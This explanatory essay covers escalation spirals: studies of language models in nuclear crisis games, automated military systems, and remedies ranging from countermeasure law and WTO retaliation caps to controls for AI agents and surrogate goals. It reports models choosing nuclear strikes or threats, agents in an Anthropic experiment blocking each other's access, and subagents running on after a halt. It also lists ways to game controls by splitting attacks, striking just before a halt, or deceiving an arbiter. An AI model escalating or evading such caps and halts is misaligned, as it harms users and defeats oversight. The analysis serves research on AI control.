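Much of the concern about language models in crises goes back to an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), which tested five models that are now obsolete. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. According to a summary by Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and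 violent or nuclear actions were rare.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the simulation to see whether an ordinary user could reduce the escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and only the scenario that began without a conflict. They ran each version ten times.

One change was to the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next word. The others added short passages to the instructions. The scores below are averages per country. Peaceful actions lower the score by up to 2 points, and a nuclear attack adds 60.

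| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Think first about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think first about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only about 8 per cent. This seems to have worked less well than making the model write out its own plan for calming the situation.

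The best changes slowed the escalation but didn't prevent it. On the last day, the average escalation score was 11.1 in the original version and about 6.5 with the instruction to consider de-escalation. No nuclear attacks occurred with that instruction, but the ten original simulations had only about six, which could have come from one or two runs.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results can also support the opposite view, because if a calming instruction of fewer than 50 words can more than halve escalation, a careless or hostile user might raise it as easily. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. In Payne's game, GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended match against another model because it held back. An official whose adviser kept losing might well remove the calming instruction.

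A lower temperature makes a model more predictable, which is reassuring only if its most likely answer is peaceful. If that answer is to attack, lowering the temperature makes an attack more likely.

### One decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models on single decisions, with no opponent to respond. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to choose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country was deciding, added or left out sentences that raised the pressure, and asked every question five times with the options in random order.

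No model chose to use nuclear weapons in as much as 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8 per cent of answers from ERNIE and 23 per cent from GLM, both Chinese models, and nearly all of those answers were threats.

The models' choices depended more on which country they advised than on added pressure. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Telling them that the state's survival was in danger and raising the idea of a nuclear strike added at most 8 percentage points, and the effect was significant for only three models. Jensen and colleagues do not call the gap between countries a bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned its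 policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

The models also often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and 24 per cent of the questions drew both nuclear and non-nuclear answers from the same model. A single run is therefore weak evidence of what a model tends to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

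### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 reached a score of 450 or more in 64 per cent of its appearances in the crisis game and chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in the benchmark.

| Study | Decisions in a row | Options | Nuclear attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 14 days | 27 | rare, but in most of the models |
| Elbaum and Panter (no changes) | 14 days | 27 | 0.08 out of 32 actions per country |
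| Payne | up to 40 turns | 30 | strikes or strategic threats in 20 of 21 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 1 | 5 | under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap arises because each game involves many decisions. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. So about half of a model's games could include a strike even if the model almost never recommends one when asked once.

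The rest has to come from the design of the games or from the models reacting to each other. Payne rewarded the more forceful side, while the benchmark gave no rewards. Payne's ladder had ten nuclear options, which let a model approach a strike in small steps. With only five options, a model has to jump from conventional force to a nuclear threat. Researchers could find out which of these differences matters by changing one at a time, for example by removing the territorial reward for escalation while keeping the same ladder and scenarios.

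A fixed list of options can also force a model into a choice it would not otherwise make. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, models picked it in 19 per cent of the escalation cases, usually proposing a mixture of the listed options instead, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

### What a human baseline would add

None of these four studies had people play the same game or answer the same questions. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts, in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and made different choices when the scenario changed.

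In Payne's game, a human baseline would show how much of the escalation comes from the rules. If experts with the same briefings and scoring also launched nuclear strikes in most games, the game would be the more likely explanation, but if they rarely did, the models would look much more dangerous. The benchmark also needs a human baseline for consistency, because nobody knows how often an expert asked the same question five times would give the same answer each time.

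Payne compares the models' behaviour with that of real states, none of which has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is unfair because only the real leaders faced real deaths. Human wargame players would be a better baseline, since they also know that they are playing a game.

### Automated forces

In all these games, each turn began only after both sides had finished thinking. Military systems that fire back automatically would raise a separate problem, speed, whether or not they contained a language model. Fujimoto and Benz argue that the speed, autonomy and possible unpredictability of military AI create new paths to escalation that traditional deterrence may not handle. Elbaum and Panter, who are otherwise optimistic, agree that acting very fast can be a weakness, since leaders in a crisis often need to slow events down until tempers cool.

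The runaway book prices on Amazon took weeks to peak because the sellers' programs changed them only once a day. If the programs had updated prices once a second, the same climb would have taken under a minute, and nobody would have noticed in time to stop it.

Speed alone doesn't make an exchange grow. Suppose two automated systems reply every 30 seconds, and a commander needs ten minutes to find out what is happening and intervene. By then the systems will have sent 20 replies. At a gain of 1.38, the last reply is more than 600 times the size of the first attack. At a gain of 0.8, it is about 1 per cent of that size, and the exchange is practically over. Speed is dangerous when the two sides' gains multiply to 1 or more, and neither side can be sure how the other's system is set.

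Even a short exchange can turn an error into a conflict. If a faulty sensor reports an attack and a machine strikes back before a person has time to catch the mistake, the other side has suffered a real attack, and discovering the fault does not undo the damage. An automatic defence that only shoots down incoming missiles does the attacker no new harm, so it gives them much less to retaliate against.

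Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Human control does not guarantee enough time to question the information behind a decision. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme that uses AI to sort incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions, and its plans include nuclear command and communications.

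An exploratory RAND wargame tested the argument about speed. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020), players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much human control to keep over them. Players changed these settings to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. Handing control to a machine can make a threat more believable because it removes the chance to reconsider, so a player who wants to look determined has a reason to give up the ability to correct a mistake.

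The wargame shows that such a chain of events is plausible, but not how likely it is. It was a single game, and its machines existed only as rules and assumptions, so they behaved as the people involved thought real ones would. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to run the actual software against itself many times, insert false alarms, and record how many replies followed before a person could step in.

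## What stops a spiral?

A spiral continues only while both sides base the size of each reply on the other's last move. Some remedies give them a different basis for choosing a reply, some slow or change the exchange, and others take the decision away from them.

### Measuring the reply against the injury

International law allows a state to answer another state's breach of its obligations with a *countermeasure*, a peaceful act that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a treaty right. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted the main rules in 2001. Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered" (United Nations, *Article 51. Proportionality*). According to the research institute Chatham House (2024), a countermeasure must aim to make the other state stop or repair the breach, not to punish that state.

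The commentary in ILSA's *Countermeasures* lists further conditions. The injured state must first demand that the other state comply, and offer to negotiate. It may act only against the state responsible, and its measures must be reversible as far as possible. It must stop once the breach has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

A state may take a countermeasure only in response to a wrongful act. Under the United Nations' *Article 22*, a valid countermeasure is not itself wrongful, so the state it targets has no right to take a countermeasure in return. If this law applied in Ada and Ben's market and Ben did £10 of damage to Ada, she could do £10 of damage to him, and he would have no lawful reply. If she did £30 of damage instead, her reply would be a breach and Ben could answer it.

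The proportionality limit is loose in practice. In 1978 France stopped the airline Pan Am from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast. The United States responded by ordering the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. A tribunal accepted the order, although it was economically more severe than France's action. In the award, extracted in IILJ's *Air Services Arbitration France v. US* (2016), the tribunal weighed "questions of principle" as well as the companies' losses, and thought that judges could only approximate proportionality. A lawful reply can therefore have a gain above 1, and because most governments think their own principles important, they can use them to justify a stronger reply.

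The International Court of Justice took a stricter view in a dispute over the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river in 1992. The court held that Hungary had broken the treaty governing the project, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. The court ruled in 1997, too late to restrain either side during the dispute.

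The greatest weakness of the law on countermeasures is that a state can reply before any court confirms the first wrong, though it acts "at its peril" if it has misjudged, according to the ILSA commentary. If two governments each believe the other broke the law first, both will regard their own replies as lawful. Two contrite tit-for-tat players have the same problem after a misread move. A government can also exploit the rule by presenting an attack as the answer to an earlier injury. Chatham House notes a debate over how many of the conditions bind all states.

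### Trade retaliation with a ceiling

A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may retaliate against another only as a last resort, after the WTO, rather than the member itself, has ruled that the other broke the rules and has authorised the retaliation. If the two sides disagree about the amount of retaliation, arbitrators set it at the level of the harm caused by the breach.

In 1999 the United States asked to retaliate against $520 million a year of European trade over the European Union's banana import rules. WTO arbitrators put the harm at $191.4 million a year and limited the retaliation to that amount. The American request was 2.7 times the harm they found. The United States had begun to act before the decision, and a WTO panel later ruled against it for doing so. The two sides settled the dispute in 2001.

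In a dispute over hormone-treated beef, also in 1999, the United States asked for $202 million and got $116.8 million, while Canada asked for C$75 million and got C$11.3 million. The governments may have inflated their claims to bargain, or they may have seen their own injuries as worse than they were, as players in the dictator games did. Either way, letting the injured side choose the figure would have led to larger retaliation.

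WTO retaliation generally covers only future harm, so a government can break the rules for years while the case proceeds and owe nothing for that period. The ceiling also does little for a country too small to retaliate effectively. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate by up to $21 million a year over American restrictions on online gambling, but it never did. And large countries can ignore the procedure, as the United States and China did in April 2025 when they set their own tariffs.

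### Paying for the harm

Many societies with feuds and no police have let the offender's family pay compensation instead of suffering revenge. The laws of King Æthelberht of Kent, from around the year 600, set payments of 50 shillings for an eye, 20 for a thumb and 6 for a front tooth. A fixed payment gives both families a reference point that doesn't depend on how angry they are.

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described a similar custom in *The Nuer* (1940), a study of cattle herders in what is now South Sudan. A killer took refuge with a ritual figure called the leopard-skin chief, who negotiated a payment of forty to fifty cattle. The dead man's family was honour-bound to refuse at first. The chief could not force them to accept, but his threat of a curse let them do so without looking weak.

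Paying compensation for a killing did not always end the hostility, and a rich family could afford more killings than a poor one. Accounts of this custom describe how people settled feuds, but they don't compare similar killings with and without payment, so we can't tell from them how many deaths the payments prevented.

In *Retaliation, Remedies, and Contracts*, Mittlaender and Buskens (2019) made that kind of comparison using a laboratory game with 160 people. A buyer stood to gain 10 points from a trade, but the seller could back out, for example because someone else had offered more. The buyer could then spend 2 points to take 10 from the seller. In one version the seller had made no promise, in another the seller had promised to trade, and in a third the buyer could also claim damages of 10 points, equal to the lost gain. The table shows how often buyers retaliated.

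| Why the seller backed out | No promise | Promise | Promise with damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better offer elsewhere | 31% | 58% | 12% |
| Much better offer elsewhere | 30% | 49% | 23% |
| Production had become very expensive | 21% | 17% | 20% |

Damages greatly reduced retaliation against sellers who had broken a promise for profit. They made no real difference when sellers broke a promise to avoid a heavy loss, because buyers seldom punished that anyway. Mittlaender and Buskens conclude that unfairness drives retaliation more than the broken promise or the lost money.

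The damages covered the buyer's loss, but they also left the seller with less. A seller who took the slightly better offer kept 15 points without damages and only 5 after paying them, less than the buyer's 10. A seller who took the much better offer still had 15 after paying. Buyers retaliated more against the seller who kept 15, which suggests that some were reacting to the seller's remaining profit. Compensation equal to the loss may therefore leave some resentment when the offender still comes out ahead.

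The game also ended after the buyer's decision, so it shows that compensation can prevent a first act of revenge, but not whether it can stop a chain of retaliation. Anyone who gains more from an offence than they owe in damages can also pay and offend again. In the game, damages sharply reduced how often sellers backed out when the other offer was slightly better, but had little effect when it was much better.

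### Osgood's announced concessions

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side in an arms race to begin reversing it alone. That side should announce a small concession, invite the other side to respond in its own way, and carry out the concession on schedule even if no response comes. It should then make more concessions, and larger ones if the other side reciprocates. It should never concede so much that it weakens its ability to defend itself, and it should answer any attack firmly but not excessively. Osgood called the method *graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction*, or GRIT.

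A generous tit-for-tat player forgives without explanation, so the other side may see this as weakness or a mistake. Osgood's announcement is meant to prevent that. In laboratory games run by the psychologist Svenn Lindskold, announced concessions generally drew more cooperation than tit for tat did, although the players had much less to lose than governments do.

The best-known historical case began in June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy pledged that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union published the speech in full and made conciliatory gestures of its own, and that August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. But they might have reached agreement without the pledge, because Kennedy also announced new test-ban talks in the speech, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both the American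 and Soviet governments eight months earlier.

A later attempt failed. The Soviet Union stopped all nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to join it. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. But in September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. By then the Cold War was nearly over, so the success is weak evidence that concessions work between determined enemies.

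A simulation in *Escalation and Deescalation*, based on Richardson's equations, suggests that it matters which side makes the concession. One party was determined to escalate, and its opponent escalated too, despite being conciliatory. When the first party switched to strong de-escalation, both sides de-escalated.

Osgood's limits on the size of a concession protect a country from an opponent that takes the concession and gives nothing back. By Kydd's reasoning, these limits also make the concession less convincing, because an aggressor could make the same one without losing much.

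### Pauses and direct lines

Some spirals begin with an error, and a pause can give people time to find it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate, and two days later India publicly admitted a technical malfunction. If both countries had followed a rule of answering the last move immediately, the accident would have led to an exchange of missiles. Correcting the error also required India to admit it, and Pakistan complained that India had not warned it immediately.

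During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship, not to join the war. Soviet leaders might otherwise have mistaken the rescue mission for an attack.

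A direct phone line works only if both sides want to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Either side can also lie on the line, or agree to a pause and use it to rearm. Cooling-off periods reduced aggression in the vendetta game, but the players could not prepare a new attack while they waited.

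### Mediators, courts and superiors

Argentina and Chile came close to war in 1978 over three islands at the southern tip of South America. Both had agreed to arbitration, but Argentina rejected the ruling, which gave the islands to Chile. Its forces were about to invade when Pope John Paul II offered to mediate. Neither government had to accept his proposals, but both could stand down at the Pope's request without appearing to yield to the other. They signed a treaty in 1984 that left the islands with Chile and limited its rights in the surrounding sea.

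The political scientist Kyle Beardsley found that mediators often help to end a crisis between states, but that the resulting peace can be fragile, especially if they obtained it through pressure that later disappears. A party can also accept mediation just to gain time. *Escalation and Deescalation* calls the effectiveness of negotiation, mediation and arbitration well established, which is too strong a claim for mediation between states.

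A court with power over both sides can settle which one wronged the other first, which the parties can't do for themselves. But one side may be able to disable the court. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can now block the ruling by appealing to a body that can't sit.

Retaliation continues even in a country with working courts. Mittlaender and Buskens cite an estimate that it accounts for about 20 per cent of homicides in the United States. This may be partly because some people can't use the courts, such as a drug dealer whose shipment is stolen.

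### Controls for AI agents

Many of these remedies have a counterpart for AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes several suitable controls, though not specifically as remedies for retaliation. The table adapts some of them to a conflict like the one in Anthropic's experiment, where three agents each had instructions to rewrite the same application in a different programming language.

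| Remedy | What it could be in practice | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on replies | an agent may block another's access at most five times in a dispute | stay just within the cap, or split one attack among several agents |
| Halt | after the fifth block, all the agent's programs stop until a person decides | provoke a rival's agent until it halts |
| Record of ownership | each file lists the agent responsible, its user and its instructions | register false claims or fake identities |
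| Channel for stating goals | agents must post their instructions before changing another's work | lie about the instructions, or use the channel to collude |
| Neutral arbiter | a manager or a separate model decides whose version stays | flatter, mislead or take control of the arbiter |

A cap can limit the number of replies or their size. At a gain of 1.38, stopping after five replies would keep the last one to about five times the opening attack. Limiting size is more useful to an operator who controls only one of the agents. If the operator limits its agent's replies to half the harm received, and the opponent has a gain of 1.38, each full exchange is 0.69 times the one before. If the opponent opens with a £10 attack, the total damage can't exceed about £48. With a limit of 70 per cent, the quarrel would still die out, but the total could reach £500.

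The smaller the permitted reply, the more an attacker can gain. An attacker that makes £8 by doing £10 of damage, and loses only £5 to the reply, is £3 better off each time and has reason to continue. A cap on retaliation is therefore safer when combined with defences that don't harm the other side, such as keeping backups or restoring access.

Stock exchanges have long used halts, suspending trading after a sharp fall. China introduced such a rule in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after two halts in four trading days. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before trading stopped. An AI agent that knows a halt is coming could likewise use its last permitted move for its most damaging attack. Players in the group feud experiment similarly saved their revenge for the final round.

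A halt must also stop any programs the agent has started. Reid and colleagues warn that subordinate agents can keep running unseen after their supervisor has stopped. They also describe reviewers who face so many requests that they approve them automatically. Returning a decision to a person therefore helps only if that person has time to understand it.

A shared record would address the dispute over who began the fight. Reid and colleagues describe a system in which each organisation keeps part of a log and nobody can secretly alter the combined log. Agents could then check what each had done before deciding whether to retaliate. The three agents would still need someone with authority over all their users to decide whose instructions should prevail.

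Who could provide that authority depends on where the agents meet. One company can impose all five remedies on its own agents. Several companies can agree on rules for a shared platform. Reid and colleagues point out that on the open internet, nobody can issue identities to every agent, and no single operator can halt a chain of failures that spreads through shared infrastructure. One party could also pose as many independent agents, which would defeat a cap on each agent.

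Caps and halts are common in software, but none of the sources shows that any of the five remedies reduces retaliation between AI agents. The closest evidence is that some of Anthropic's agents ended their conflicts by leaving each other messages or calling in a person. Those agents chose to do so, so their behavior doesn't show that requiring these steps would reduce retaliation among agents that would otherwise keep fighting. Anthropic could test this by repeating the same conflict with one remedy added at a time.

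### Surrogate goals

The remedies described so far try to prevent or shrink a hostile act. A *surrogate goal* would let a threat go ahead, but carrying it out would not harm the person threatened. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it the following year.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give an example. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money, so she can threaten to do that instead. If the advertisements would damage Bob's business by $500 (an invented figure), the possible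 results are:

| Alice threatens to | If the agent gives in | If it refuses and she acts |
|---|---|---|
| run the advertisements | Bob leaves the market | Alice loses $100, Bob loses $500 |
| burn the money | Bob leaves the market | Alice loses $100, Bob loses nothing |

The agent has to be equally likely to give in to either threat. If it ignored the threat to burn money, Alice would go back to the advertisements. If it gave in more readily to that threat, Bob would be easier to exploit. Alice also has to believe that the agent works this way.

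Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two threats alike, using 101 invented scenarios. Simply explaining the surrogate goal to the model worked poorly. Further training on example responses came much closer to equal treatment, as did splitting the task into three separate requests. In the three-request method, the model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the equivalent ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.

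The three-request method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for the trained model.

The experiment used old models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and tested only the threatened side. No second agent had to decide whether to switch to the harmless threat, and no model replied more than once. The threatener has no positive reason to switch, because both threats work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest creating one by making the threatened agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, but they did not test this.

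### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the way parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) formally defines this as a function *f* that replaces each pair of strategies *p* with a pair *f*(*p*). Each side's payoff from *f*(*p*) must be at least its payoff from *p*, and at least one side must do better for some *p*.

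*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and the worst result comes when both dare. Each player may expect to dare while the other swerves, so they can't easily agree on a fair compromise. Instead, they agree to write their choices on paper and commit in advance to what they will do for each combination of written choices.

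| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the paper game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, but no result is worse for anyone. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them both actually dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each. For the other results, the second player makes a concession that is worth 8 to the first player and nothing to the second. The second player makes it only because the first has promised to return between 3 and 5 of the 8 points.

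The players must trust each other to keep these promises, even when the lottery calls for a real collision. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens, including promises not to use certain weapons or actions. But detecting a broken promise doesn't undo it, and without an outside enforcer the victim may only be able to retaliate.

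DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a version in which AI systems bargain as usual but, if they fail to agree, accept the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. This is still a proposal. Researchers have proved results about such agreements and run them on randomly generated games, but none of these studies shows AI agents using one to end a conflict.

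Making conflict less harmful can also encourage it. DiGiovanni warns that a party that expects only a simulated war may demand more than it would otherwise have risked. Its opponent might then refuse to take part unless it can verify that the demands would have been the same without the agreement. The two sides could also insist on different safe Pareto improvements because each prefers the one that benefits it more, and end up with another bargaining problem like the one they were trying to avoid.
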